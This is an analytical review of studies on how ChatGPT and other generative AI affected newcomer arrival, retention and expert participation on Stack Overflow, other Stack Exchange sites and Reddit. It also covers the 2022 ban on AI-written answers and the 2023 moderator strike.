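A monthly total of questions doesn't show who would have asked the missing ones. The claim that a question-and-answer site is losing newcomers may mean that fewer people arrive, that those who arrive ask less, or that people who ask once don't come back.

Suppose 1,000 people post on a site for the first time each year, and each asks two questions that year. If half of them never post, or if all of them ask only one question, the site gets 1,000 fewer questions either way, so the yearly total doesn't show which happened. If they all ask two questions and then leave for good, the total doesn't fall until the following year. The remedies also differ. A kinder rejection notice may keep someone who has already posted, but it can't reach someone who took their first problem to a chatbot.

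### How many people arrive

Sign-ups on Stack Overflow fell less than posting did. *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024) used the Data Explorer to count new accounts each month from September 2021 to September 2023. Sign-ups peaked in April 2022 and did not drop immediately after ChatGPT's release. They dipped in February 2023, recovered in April and May, and then stayed below 200,000 a month from June. In September 2023 they were 24% lower than a year before, while posts were down 40% and comments 38%.

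The paper describes the 40% as a fall in questions, but its query counts every entry in the database's table of posts, including answers. That is why its monthly totals ran from 240,000 to 280,000 when users were asking about 110,000 questions a month. Comparing one September with another removes seasonal swings, but two years of data are not enough to show whether sign-ups were already falling.

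New accounts are a poor measure of new askers, since two-thirds of the 16 million accounts that Tickoo and colleagues studied had never posted anything. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) gives a better measure by counting people who did post. Between the months before ChatGPT's release and the months after it, the number of people who asked at least one question, including those who also answered, fell 8%, from about 381,000 to 351,000. Questions fell 14%, so the average asker posted about 7% fewer. A little over half of the early loss in questions therefore came from fewer people asking, and the rest from people asking less.

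Most of the 294,000 people who asked questions without answering any after the release were not newcomers. About 32% had opened their accounts since the release, and 18% had also only asked questions in the earlier period. The remaining half had older accounts but weren't in the ask-only group before. Some were probably long-time readers who ran into a problem that the archive couldn't solve. Others had changed roles, since people who both asked and answered in the earlier period were not counted in that group. The paper gives no such breakdown for an earlier year, so it is unclear whether the 93,000 askers with new accounts were fewer than usual.

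Arrivals had clearly collapsed by 2026. *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reports 1,304 new questions on Stack Overflow for July 2026, so at most 1,304 people could have asked their first question that month. The other snapshots of that month lead to the same conclusion. The article partly blames strict moderation since 2014, under which volunteers closed or downvoted nearly half of new users' questions. That proportion is plausible, given that 42% of all new questions were closed or deleted in Stack Overflow's own figures from 2025.

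Some of the people who no longer join may still be learning where the community can't see them. *What We're No Longer Seeing* (Averick, 2026) describes more than a hundred interviews that the team behind stdlib, a free code library for scientific computing, held with its users, contributors and fellow maintainers. The interviewers hadn't set out to ask about AI, but people kept telling them that it had changed how they found projects, got help and contributed. Open-source projects used to notice newcomers because they got stuck in public, and AI now resolves much of that difficulty in private. The same could be true of Stack Overflow. A beginner who asks a chatbot trained on the site's old pandas answers is using those answers indirectly, but isn't counted among its sign-ups.

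### Casual users ask less

*Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking* (Quinn and Gutt, 2025) used difference-in-differences to estimate how ChatGPT's arrival changed the number of questions asked by casual, intensive and top users of Stack Exchange. The groups are based on how often each person had asked questions in the past, according to a summary from the Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where both researchers work. Casual users' questions fell by about 18.2%, and the other groups' questions fell much less.

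Researchers had predicted from a theory of commitment that casual users would be more likely to leave than top users. Some people belong to a group because it is useful to them, and others because they feel attached to it or feel they owe it something. A casual user weighs the benefit of an answer against the trouble of writing a question and the risk of a rude reply, and a free chatbot can answer in seconds with much less trouble and risk. A top user also gets company, standing and the pleasure of taking part, and a chatbot replaces little of that.

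Casual users' remaining questions also became more complex and more novel, while those of intensive and top users did not. Quinn and Gutt draw on information foraging theory here, which compares people looking for information to animals that stay at one feeding ground until another offers more food for the same effort. ChatGPT offered quick answers to easy questions, so casual users asked those there and brought the rest to the site. This makes the average question on the site harder even if nobody asks harder questions than before.

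The groups may differ because of loyalty, or because people who have asked many questions have few easy ones left to take to AI. In the second case, their numbers would stay steady and their questions would remain as difficult as before, even if they felt no loyalty to the community. Separating the two explanations would require comparing equally hard questions from both groups.

The 18.2% also leaves out newcomers. Quinn and Gutt grouped people by their past questions, so somebody who posted for the first time in 2023 had no record to sort by. They measured a change among people who already knew the site, so a change in who arrives can't explain the result.

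Other studies mostly agree that inexperienced users account for more of the loss. Burtch and colleagues found it concentrated among newer users, and Xue's team found broadly the same. *Engagement or entanglement* (2025), a study in *Information & Management*, reports fewer questions and fewer answers from users with less expertise, along with better and more complex questions that drew more visits. It concludes that communities became more efficient. That may be true for the people who answer, since fewer weak posts reach them. But the study also counts a beginner's missing answer as a gain, and many people learned to write good answers by writing them.

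The main exception is a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found similar declines in posting among more and less experienced users in the first six months. The study counted answers as well as questions, so even if AI mainly replaced beginners' questions, experienced users' posts could have fallen too because there were fewer questions to answer.

Kim and colleagues found that people who mainly answer were the most likely to ask about new and rising topics. They think AI is widening the gap between novices, who give it basic tasks, and experienced users, who come to the site for the latest expertise. This finding and Quinn and Gutt's on novelty seem to conflict, but both can be true if experts ask the most novel questions throughout while casual users' questions become more novel than they used to be.

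### People who ask once and don't come back

Retention was low long before ChatGPT, and Helic and Santos, in the published version of *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*, treat it as an existing problem that ChatGPT made worse. In *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions*, 17% of the people who only asked questions before ChatGPT's release did the same afterward. Without a comparable figure for two earlier periods, it is unclear whether that was unusual.

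The best evidence on this comes from *Generative AI and interrupted peripheral participation*, an August 2026 preprint by Du and colleagues. The title refers to the idea that people join a community by first doing small, low-risk things at its edge, such as asking a simple question. According to SmarterArticles, the study followed seven Stack Exchange sites from 2016 to 2025, all with the same software, reputation points and moderation tools. It grouped the sites by how easily a machine could produce their kind of knowledge and a user could check it, then compared the groups before and after ChatGPT's release using difference-in-differences, synthetic controls and placebo dates.

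| Sites | Newcomers still active after a year, before generative AI | After generative AI | Fall in percentage points | Fall relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | 5.5 | 48% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | 3.0 | 24% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | 1.8 | 26% |

Du and colleagues report that retention fell further on sites where AI can do more. This is true in percentage points, but relative to where each group started, the science sites lost no more than cooking and travel, and only the code-heavy sites lost more. The code-heavy sites also started with higher retention than cooking and travel, where many people presumably ask about one trip or recipe and have no reason to return.

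In the table, newcomer retention also fell by about a quarter on sites such as cooking and travel, where chatbots should have mattered least. Either people on those sites were using chatbots too, or something else was making newcomers leave everywhere. If retention on the code-heavy sites had also fallen by a quarter, it would have been about 8.6% instead of 6.0%. That difference of about 2.6 percentage points is the part of the decline that is easiest to credit to AI's skill with code.

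Among people with only one or two recorded interactions, retention fell significantly only on the code-heavy sites, from 9.5% to 6.2%. Among those with ten or more, it went from 57.7% to 54.1% on the code-heavy sites and rose on the cooking and travel sites, but the change was not significant on any group of sites. The effect seems to fall on casual users, as it did in Quinn and Gutt's data. But these sites are small, and a real drop of three or four points among a few dozen regulars would be hard to tell from chance.

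The figures may also understate the fall in retention. Someone who joined in June 2022 had ChatGPT available for more than half of the following year. If such people are counted in the period before generative AI, that period's retention rate is too low.

SmarterArticles also reports that first-time posters' share of askers fell by similar amounts on all three kinds of site. Du and colleagues conclude that AI affects who returns more than who first arrives. But that share doesn't measure how many people arrived. Activity on the code-heavy sites had fallen by about 80% from its peak in 2020, compared with about 40% on cooking and travel. If first-time askers went from, say, 60% to 50% of all askers on both, and the number of askers fell in line with activity, there would be 83% fewer first-time askers on the code-heavy sites and 50% fewer on the others. So arrivals probably fell much further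 on the code-heavy sites too. This is consistent with the preprint, according to which too few newcomers now arrive to replace the regulars who leave.

### AI may have answered the second question, or different people may have arrived

Retention can fall because newcomers become less likely to stay, or because a smaller share of them are the kind who tend to stay. Suppose half of a site's newcomers are learners, 20% of whom are still around a year later, and half are passers-by, 3% of whom are. Overall retention is 11.5%, as it was on the code-heavy sites. If chatbots start to answer the learners' later questions and only 9% of learners stay, retention drops to 6%. It also drops to 6% if those who arrive behave as before but learners shrink from half of all arrivals to about 18%, because most of them now take even their first question to a chatbot.

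The mix of questions on Stack Overflow shifted even more than the mix of people arriving. In Han and colleagues' ratings, basic questions, most of which learners ask, lost about four-fifths of their share of Python questions. The two code-heavy sites are also a special case. One is about artificial intelligence, and after November 2022 it may well have attracted people who were curious about ChatGPT, asked one question about it, and had no reason to come back.

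Some newcomers now come to the site because a chatbot couldn't solve their problem. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* found 2,193 questions that mention ChatGPT, and new users wrote 731 of them. That is about a third, which is close to their share of askers in general, so they weren't especially likely to arrive this way. In a sample of 86 of the new users' questions, 93% said that the asker had tried ChatGPT first, compared with 82% for people with older accounts. Someone who arrives this way may never have a second problem that the chatbot can't solve. Moderators had also removed more than a fifth of the questions the researchers examined, which can't have encouraged newcomers to return. The numbers are very small, partly because few people mention what they tried.

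Quinn and Gutt's result points to the other explanation. They compared people who already had a record on the site, and those people still asked less, so AI must have answered some questions they would otherwise have asked there. The 18.2% drop they found is much smaller than a halving, however, and comes from a broader set of sites.

Both explanations probably hold, and AI is behind both, but the retention rate doesn't reflect them equally. If learners go straight to a chatbot and never post, the rate doesn't count them, so its fall from 11.5% to 6.0% understates how many future regulars the sites have lost. Comparing newcomers from before and after ChatGPT whose first questions were equally basic would help greatly in separating the two explanations.

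### Fewer ties between groups, and longer waits

Du and colleagues also looked at who answers whom. On a healthy site, people form clusters around topics, and some of them also answer people in other clusters. Sociologists call the ties inside a cluster bonding and the ties between clusters bridging. Modularity measures how sharply a network divides into clusters, and the usual formula is

$$M = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{L} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

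where $L$ is the number of links in the network, $L_c$ the number inside cluster $c$, and $d_c$ the number of link ends that belong to its members. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the cluster by chance. With two clusters of equal size, $M$ is simply 0.5 minus the share of links that cross between them. If 20% of the links cross, $M$ is 0.30.

On the code-heavy sites, modularity rose by an estimated 0.085 in the main analysis and 0.158 in the analysis using synthetic controls. In the two-cluster example, these rises would mean that crossing links fell from 20% to 11.5% and to about 4%, respectively. The typical number of steps from one user to another also grew. A third measure, which compares links outside a group with links inside it, moved in the same direction, but it failed the researchers' test for an earlier trend, so it is weak evidence.

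The weaker ties between clusters on the code-heavy sites may simply result from heavy losses of activity, with no separate effect of AI on how people connect. SmarterArticles sees strong evidence of such an effect in the cooking and travel sites, which lost about 40% of their activity but kept their shape. That evidence would be stronger if the code-heavy sites had also lost 40%, but they lost twice as much. A network that thins out tends to break into pieces, which raises its modularity even if the links disappear at random. One of the preprint's diagrams shows the connected core of the Data Science site shrinking from 70 users in 2019 to four in 2024, too few for the network's shape to reveal much.

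The researchers also ruled out the possibility that a few very active users had taken over most of the remaining conversations. That would have made links more unequal, but on the code-heavy sites they became more equal.

Askers also waited longer for a first answer, with the median rising by two to five hours on all three kinds of site. That is a large increase for a network where the typical wait was under three hours in *The Myopia of Crowds*, and it gives newcomers another reason not to return. Du and colleagues found longer waits where modularity was higher, but describe this only as an association. Their results suggest modularity isn't the main cause, because waits rose just as widely on sites whose networks kept the same structure. A shortage of people answering is a simpler explanation. Longer waits can't explain why retention fell most on the code-heavy sites unless newcomers there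 are much less patient.

### Newcomers to Reddit

Nobody has measured retention on Reddit in the same way. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* counts posts without identifying who wrote them. Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to follow individual accounts because their sample includes forums for grief, abuse and suicidal crisis, where a posting history might reveal who a member is. A steady number of posts could therefore hide a loss of newcomers if regulars posted more.

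The Reddit result rules out an overall fall as large as Quinn and Gutt's 18.2%, but that figure is for casual users alone. If casual users wrote half of a forum's posts and cut back by 18.2%, the total would fall by about 9%. Even a 9% fall is unlikely on Reddit's informational forums, though the study was likely to detect a decline only if it was about 14% or more.

The indirect evidence is mildly encouraging. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study by Koonchanok that found no decline on one test-preparation forum after ChatGPT's release, and a rise in one kind of request for help. Students leave such a forum after the exam, so it can keep its numbers only if new students keep arriving. However, the study had no comparison group and covered only one forum.

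Reddit posts also became longer, as Stack Overflow questions did. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of sampled posts with at least 200 characters of text rose by 21 points in both informational forums (from 54% to 75%) and hobby forums (from 21% to 42%). Because the rise was the same in both, it is weak evidence that beginners with short, simple questions had left the informational forums in particular.

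AI has also sent new people to Reddit. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes people without technical backgrounds who take up image generation and soon have to write scripts, fix bugs and configure hardware, especially if they run the models on their own computers. Many of them go to Reddit forums such as r/StableDiffusion, which is devoted to one of those models, and face fewer barriers there. According to the same paper, some people feel ashamed or judged when they post on Stack Overflow, though ten years ago someone with a broken Python script might have had to ask there anyway.

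Ibrahim and Zaki did not count these newcomers, because their study included only forums founded by the end of 2017, before today's generative AI tools existed.

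## Which established contributors keep answering and which leave

A community with few newcomers can keep going for some time if its experienced answerers stay, but studies disagree about whether they do. Burtch and colleagues found that Stack Overflow's early losses were concentrated among newer users, and Du and colleagues found no significant fall in retention among people with ten or more interactions on smaller Stack Exchange sites. Both results suggest that established contributors stayed. But INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing*, a summary of the work by del Rio-Chanona's team, describes a decline among users from novices to experts, and Kenny Ching found that Stack Overflow's most respected users were leaving at a rising rate. Kim and colleagues' findings fall somewhere in between.

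### Fewer answers, more of them accepted

Kim and colleagues followed Stack Overflow users from 30 November 2021 to 29 November 2023, a year on each side of ChatGPT's release. They focused on 20,650 "producers", who mostly answered questions, and 11,324 "consumers", who mostly asked them.

The mostly-answerers initially wrote about 3.8 answers a week each. That average must cover only people who answered at least once in a given week, because 20,650 people writing at that pace would have produced about four million answers a year, and the whole site received 2.5 million in two years. When ChatGPT came out, the average immediately dropped by about 0.2 answers a week, then fell faster than before. By November 2023 it was about a quarter below the earlier trend. An average like this leaves out people who stop answering altogether, so the group's total output probably fell by more.

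The number of questions they asked didn't change significantly, and 8.85% of their questions carried one of the site's fastest-rising tags. That was the highest share of any group, compared with 6.23% for users who mostly asked questions.

At the start of the period, askers accepted about 40% of the answers from users who mostly answered questions, and that share rose by 2.3 percentage points when ChatGPT came out. For users who mostly asked questions, the share started at 34%, dropped by 2 points and kept falling. Kim and colleagues conclude that established answerers gained recognition.

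But acceptance rates can rise without answers getting better if each answer has fewer rivals. If askers accept an answer half the time, each answer has a 25% chance on average when a question gets two answers and a 50% chance when it gets only one. Kim and colleagues found that people faced fewer rival answers immediately after ChatGPT's release. They use this to rule out stiffer competition as the reason people who mostly asked questions did worse. That reasoning is sound, but weaker competition could explain a good part of the gain among people who mostly answered.

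Acceptance rates rose most for the least experienced users. Askers accepted about 17% of answers from low-activity users, and that share rose by 5.3 points. Being established therefore can't by itself explain the rise in acceptance.

### The mostly-askers who stopped answering

The paper's most surprising result is that people who mostly ask questions seemed to answer more. Their weekly average rose by 0.175 answers, or about 16%, when ChatGPT was released. Kim and colleagues suggest that some of these people had always wanted to help and AI enabled them to write answers, so researchers may have been wrong to call them free riders. But the paper's breakdown of who answered supports a more ordinary explanation. The totals below multiply the number of people by the average number of answers per person.

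| Mostly-askers | People | Answers each, before release | Answers each, after release | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in both years | 2,802 | 2.77 | 2.75 | 7,760 | 7,710 |
| Answered only before | 4,506 | 1.83 | none | 8,250 | 0 |
| Answered only after | 611 | none | 2.36 | 0 | 1,440 |
| Everyone who answered | 7,308 before, 3,413 after | 2.19 | 2.68 | 16,010 | 9,150 |

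The number of mostly-askers who answered any questions fell by more than half. Those who stopped had written fewer answers each than those who continued, so the average per answerer rose even though those who continued wrote no more than before. The group's total number of answers fell by 43%, close to the 41% drop in questions across the whole site between 2022 and 2023.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge the departures and also credit the 611 people who answered only after the release. A chatbot may well have helped some of them. But they added about 1,400 answers, compared with about 8,200 lost from people who left, and Kim and colleagues don't report how many people who mostly ask questions start answering in an ordinary year.

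To look for signs of chatbot help, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer a random sample of 54,575 questions and scored how similar in meaning each person's answer was to GPT-3.5's. The average score for people who mostly asked questions started at about 0.56 and rose by 0.018 when ChatGPT was released, while the average for people who mostly answered barely changed.

But the mostly-answerers had scored about 0.62 since before ChatGPT existed, so a high score seems to depend partly on whether an answer is competent and to the point. The mostly-askers' average could have risen because some of them pasted in chatbot text, or because those who wrote the weakest answers had left.

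### A break that comes from sorting people by past activity

Kim and colleagues sorted people by what they had posted up to 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT came out. That timing creates a problem for any result about how much each group posted.

Suppose a site has 2,000 contributors. Half of them write 15 posts each in one year while the other half write 5, and the two halves swap every year, so the site always gets 20,000 posts a year. A researcher who picks everyone with at least ten posts in 2022 gets the 1,000 people who wrote 15, and their output falls by two-thirds in 2023. The site's total hasn't changed, but the researcher picked those people in a busy year and left out the ones who then took over.

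Roles change in the same way. People counted as mostly-askers if answers made up a fifth of their posts or fewer during the first year. That limit no longer applied in the second year, so some of them would have answered a larger share anyway, just as some mostly-answerers would have answered a smaller one. Because the limit stopped applying on the day ChatGPT appeared, an interrupted time series would count these changes as an effect of ChatGPT.

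Even before generative AI, only 57.7% of the regulars on the code-heavy sites in Du and colleagues' data were still active a year later.

Kim and colleagues reran their analysis with other thresholds for activity and role and got broadly the same results, but every version splits the data on the same day. A better check would use a placebo date, sorting people by their posts in the year to November 2021 and measuring how far the averages moved over the following year, before ChatGPT was released. Until someone does that, the size of the mostly-answerers' decline is uncertain. The acceptance results are more reliable, because the researchers didn't select people by whether askers accepted their answers.

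### Whether AI makes expertise harder to see

Over the 17 months that Ching studied, less established contributors tended to leave first, according to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026). High-reputation users were slower to leave, but their rate of leaving kept rising and steadily closed the gap, while the rate among less established contributors didn't later speed up in the same way. This order removes some of the conflict with Burtch and colleagues, whose data end in March 2023, when experts would still have looked loyal.

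Ching's working paper, *When Effort Stops Signalling*, explains the departures by what a good answer reveals about its author. Before chatbots, a clear and correct answer was hard to write without knowing the subject, so it was evidence of expertise. Suppose one answerer in ten is an expert, and that experts write a polished answer 90% of the time and everyone else 10% of the time. The chance that a polished answer came from an expert is

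$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

If chatbots let everyone else write a polished answer 60% of the time, the chance that an expert wrote a given polished answer drops to 14%. The expert's answer is as good as before, but it is much weaker evidence that an expert wrote it. Ching calls this signal compression. The people who have put the most into their knowledge lose the most from this, and some of them stop taking part.

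The idea depends on experts caring about being seen as experts, and there is good evidence that many do. Lei Xu and colleagues, in an abstract in *A Study of Stack Overflow Careers* (2015), found that users cut their reputation-earning activity by 25% after finding a new job, while other activity didn't fall in the same way. But if getting a job removes much of the career motive and users still keep up three-quarters of that activity, weaker signals alone should make experts cut back, while most keep answering.

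Research on hiring supports the idea that AI weakens the link between effort and quality. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examined proposals that workers sent to employers through an online platform. Before language models, workers who put in more effort wrote stronger proposals. Proposals written with the platform's AI tool were stronger at every level of effort, but among them, those that took more effort were weaker than those that took less. Employers therefore had less reason to take a good proposal as a sign that the applicant was keen.

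Stack Overflow should protect its experts better than a hiring platform does, because an asker can run the code to see whether it works, and each answer appears next to its author's reputation score, which may have taken ten years to earn and which a chatbot can't supply. Signal compression should therefore hurt skilled newcomers, who have no score yet, more than the high-reputation users Ching found leaving.

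Acceptance rates allow a partial test of whether askers can still tell an expert's answer from anyone else's. If they can't, the gap in acceptance should shrink. In Kim and colleagues' data, the gap between mostly-answerers and mostly-askers widened from about 6 percentage points to about 10, which counts against the theory. The gap between mostly-answerers and low-activity users narrowed from about 23 points to about 20, which fits it. Neither result is decisive, because acceptance mainly shows that the code worked, and an expert may care more about recruiters and other readers who never run it.

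The timing in the press accounts is also vague. InfrastructureNews and The Daily Blog's *AI drives experts from online community*, which carry nearly identical text, say that experts began to withdraw faster in 2022, but ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. Neither gives the rates at which people left, or how long someone had to be silent to count as having left. That length matters because someone who posts every few months and last wrote in month 15 would look like a leaver if the data ended in month 17. Departures would then seem to bunch up at the end unless the researcher allowed for this.

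Experts also have other reasons to leave. Fewer questions come in, and fewer people are around to vote on the answers. *Productivity gain, community strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) examines how the community reacted to the company's own AI projects. Moderators went on strike, and contributors vandalised content. The strike was in 2023, during the second year of Kim and colleagues' data, so some of the decline they measured may be due to protest.

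Loyalty to a community doesn't seem to guarantee that its experts stay. Kim and colleagues cite a Reddit study by Shorakaei and colleagues (2025), which found that after ChatGPT's release, expert users became less active in certain forums with a high proportion of loyal members, while newcomers posted more in forums about factual subjects.

### Whether answerers have thinned out faster than questions

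Researchers can also look for a shortage of answerers without following individual contributors. If answerers leave faster than the number of questions falls, more questions should go unanswered, which is part of the reasoning behind Sun's diagnostic.

The published figures for Stack Overflow are patchy. In Helic and Santos's early counts, answers fell only slightly faster than questions. *SBOM Challenges for Developers* (2025) reports that 27.6% of questions posted since the start of 2021 had no answer and 37.2% had an accepted one. The staff figures from February 2025 look much worse, implying that at least 45% of the new questions still online had no answer.

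Part of the rise from 28% to 45% is an artefact. New questions have had less time to attract an answer, and Stack Overflow automatically deletes some old questions that never got one, which makes earlier years look better than they were. The rise is large enough that some of it is probably real, but even a real rise wouldn't prove that answerers left faster than askers.

Ratings by Han and colleagues suggest that the questions also became harder to answer. *SBOM Challenges for Developers* studied 40 questions about software bills of materials, which are inventories of the components inside a program, and found that 37.5% had no answer and only 15% had an accepted one. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates how an obscure subject can lower the answer rate, since even a well-staffed site would struggle with a subject that few people know.

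*What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* compiled a complete yearly record of Ethereum Stack Exchange from all 54,637 questions posted there between 2016 and 2025.

| Year | Questions | Share that got an answer | Median wait for a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,316 | 81.9% | 3.35 hours |
| 2023 | 4,988 | 80.9% | 5.08 hours |
| 2024 | 2,411 | 79.8% | 8.43 hours |
| 2025 | 873 | 69.0% | 12.83 hours |

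Between 2022 and 2024, the number of questions fell by 71% but the share answered fell by only 2 percentage points, so the remaining answerers roughly kept up. In 2025 they fell behind, and the share dropped by 11 points. A change in topics explains almost none of the longer-term fall in the share answered, though questions within a topic may have become harder.

The wait grew every year, even while the answer rate held. This can happen on a shrinking site even if the number of answerers per question stays the same. Suppose 100 people could answer a question, and each looks at the site once a day at a random time. The first arrives after about 14 minutes on average. If the site shrinks to a tenth of the questions and ten such people, each has no more work than before, but the first now takes more than two hours to arrive on average. Longer waits are therefore weak evidence that the number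 of answerers fell faster than the number of questions.

Acceptance is also a poor measure, because someone who waits 13 hours may solve the problem with a chatbot and never return to accept an answer. Newcomers also accept answers less often, and people with fewer than 100 reputation points asked 41% of the Ethereum site's questions before 2023 and 66% afterwards. By the paper's calculation, this shift accounts for up to 59% of the fall in acceptance, though that is an overestimate because recent users have had less time to earn points.

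On the Ethereum site, the number of answerers seems to have fallen faster than the number of questions only in 2025. Stack Overflow's figures are consistent with a similar delay, but there are too few of them to show when it ended.

### A larger share of far fewer answers

The Ethereum record also shows how one study can find experts returning while another finds them leaving, because experts' share of accepted answers can rise while the number they write falls. Users with at least 10,000 reputation points wrote 9.0% of accepted answers in 2024 and 23.6% in 2025. But the total number of accepted answers fell from about 720 to 212, so these users wrote roughly 65 in 2024 and 50 in 2025. Their share more than doubled because the number of accepted answers from everyone else fell faster.

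Retention measures can hide a decline in a similar way. Depending on how a study defines "active," someone who goes from 200 answers a year to two may still count as retained. The regulars Du and colleagues studied could therefore have stayed on their small sites while writing much less, as the people who mostly answered questions on Stack Overflow did.

Kim and colleagues' data end in November 2023, when Stack Overflow was still getting tens of thousands of questions a month. By late 2025 it was getting a few thousand, so a finding that core contributors were staying in 2023 is weak evidence that they stayed through 2025.

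A rough calculation suggests that most of the 20,650 contributors who mainly answered questions answered no new ones in September 2026. Over the two years that Kim and colleagues studied, the site received about 1.4 answers per question. At that rate, the 969 questions asked that September would have drawn about 1,300 answers. Even if each answer had come from a different member of the group, 94% of the group would have written none.

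Ordinary turnover could account for most of that loss. If 57.7% of regulars stay from one year to the next, as on Du and colleagues' code-heavy sites, about 2,300 of the 20,650 would be left after four years. Veterans probably leave more slowly than that, and two small sites are weak evidence about Stack Overflow. Still, many of the people who answered questions in 2022 would have stopped by now even without AI. In earlier years other people replaced those who left, but by September 2026 at most about 1,300 people, including replacements, could have been answering new questions.

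## AI-written answers and the dispute over banning them

People who still post on question-and-answer sites can have a chatbot write their posts. Within days of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow's volunteers faced large numbers of AI-written answers that read well but were often wrong. The moderators banned these answers on 5 December 2022, and a dispute over enforcing the ban helped cause a strike six months later.

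### The ban of December 2022

Stack Overflow's moderators called the ban on AI-generated answers temporary and promised a final ruling after consulting the community, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Answers Temporarily Banned on Coding Site Stack Overflow* (2022). Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes their reasons: ChatGPT's answers were wrong too often, usually looked as if they might be right, and took almost no effort to produce. Many of the people posting them lacked the expertise or the willingness to check them first.

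The problem was hard to contain because someone can paste in a chatbot's answer in a minute, while an expert may need ten to find the flaw in it. The moderators therefore threatened sanctions against anyone they believed had used ChatGPT, even for posts that would otherwise have been acceptable. Users strongly approved of the ban, giving it a net score of 5,249 upvotes, which Scholtz and colleagues say is the highest ever on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's forum for discussing policy.

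The complaint about accuracy concerned the ChatGPT of 2022, and today's models get far more programming questions right. The reasons on the site's help page are still relevant. According to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, those reasons are that visitors expect a person to have written the answers, AI can't reliably cite its sources, and anyone who wants an AI answer can easily get one elsewhere. The last reason gets stronger as chatbots improve.

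### The order to stop suspending people

On 29 May 2023, the company privately asked moderators to stop flagging AI-written content, and the next day it published a policy that conflicted with the version it had sent them. Under the new policy, moderators had to stop suspending people for posts they suspected a chatbot had written. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the dispute in *AI Didn’t Start the Fire* from 2,070 messages on Meta Stack Exchange and interviews with 14 current and former users, moderators and employees.

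The moderators believed the company was blaming them for relying on AI detectors and driving away newcomers who had used AI to write their answers.

The worry about false accusations is justified. Suppose a chatbot wrote 50 of 1,000 answers, and a detector catches 45 of them but also flags 1.5% of the 950 that people wrote. Then 14 of the 59 accusations are false, or about one in four. If a chatbot wrote only 20 of the 1,000 and the detector catches 18, nearly half of the accusations are false.

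An error rate of 1.5% is plausible. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) tested an old detector, built by OpenAI to recognise GPT-2 text, on 59,947 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.5% of posts from Reddit users in general and 1.9% of posts from users who were probably autistic. Some of the flagged posts may have been AI-generated, so neither figure is a pure error rate, and better detectors exist. But *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* cites evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English writers, and Stack Overflow has many of them.

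The moderators replied that they had mostly relied on their own judgement. For example, a new account that posts six polished answers on six unrelated subjects within an hour looks suspicious even without a detector. The company's concern about newcomers was still reasonable, since a suspension is much harsher on a new user than a closed question. It could have asked moderators to warn people first or to collect better evidence, which would have protected newcomers while keeping most of the enforcement.

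### The strike and the settlement

Moderators began to organise in a private Discord channel on 1 June 2023 and made the strike public on 5 June with an open letter, which 125 moderators signed. They stopped closing questions and handling reports of bad posts. Stack Overflow's moderators had the most leverage, because the site's queues fill up as soon as they stop work. Other users joined in by not asking, answering or voting.

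The strikers wanted the company to consult the community before major changes to policy or software, and to act on what it heard. One moderator proposed that moderators should first have at least seven business days to review any mandatory rule for the whole network. Many strikers were also angry that the company had paused the release of the data dump, a free bulk copy of everything users had written, while planning to charge for access to its data.

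The moderators elected representatives to negotiate, and the strike ended in August with an agreement that gave the community a larger role in governing the network. The company acknowledged that it needed to keep consulting the community. A former community manager told Wu and colleagues that one of the main gains was a way to open discussions. This modest gain doesn't seem to have made contributors feel consulted about business deals. When the company announced its partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, its post to the community received a net score of −1,065, according to Scholtz and colleagues.

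Wu and colleagues think that AI triggered the strike but that its causes went back years. They use the terms of the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1970 that people unhappy with an organisation can either leave it (exit) or try to change it by speaking up (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes people try voice before exit. A strike falls between exit and voice, because strikers withdraw their work without leaving for good. Strikes are likely when complaints have failed and there is no good alternative to move to.

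In 2019 Stack Exchange dismissed a well-known moderator called Monica without warning and for unclear reasons, and several other moderators resigned in protest. Contributors also complained that the company made vague announcements and hadn't improved its tools as the network grew. By 2023 many of them no longer expected the company to listen. A former moderator told researchers that the same AI problem in 2015 probably wouldn't have led to a strike.

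That judgement comes with hindsight, and the researchers recruited interviewees partly through the Discord server moderators had set up for the strike. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what the strikers resented, but much weaker evidence of why the company acted as it did.

Some people left Stack Exchange. The best-known alternative is Codidact, a non-profit question-and-answer site that former Stack Exchange contributors began building after the 2019 dismissal. Some of them used both sites until 2023 and then left Stack Exchange entirely, adding "moved to Codidact" to their usernames. Others went to TopAnswers, a smaller site, or focused on their own blogs.

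Wu and colleagues describe these moves without counting them, and Codidact has stayed small. Its volunteers are spread across time zones, and it chose not to import Stack Exchange's archive on a large scale because it had too few people. A former moderator said that communities fragment rather than migrate. One contributor who stayed explained that nowhere else had people answering questions in such a formal, curated way.

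### The company's own AI answers

Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written answers appears to have stayed in place. Scholtz and colleagues say that the company overturned it in 2023, but DevClass later found it still in force. The company most likely restricted how moderators could punish people and kept the rule itself. In September 2025, *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities* (Alsup, 2025) still counted Stack Overflow among the communities that ban AI tools.

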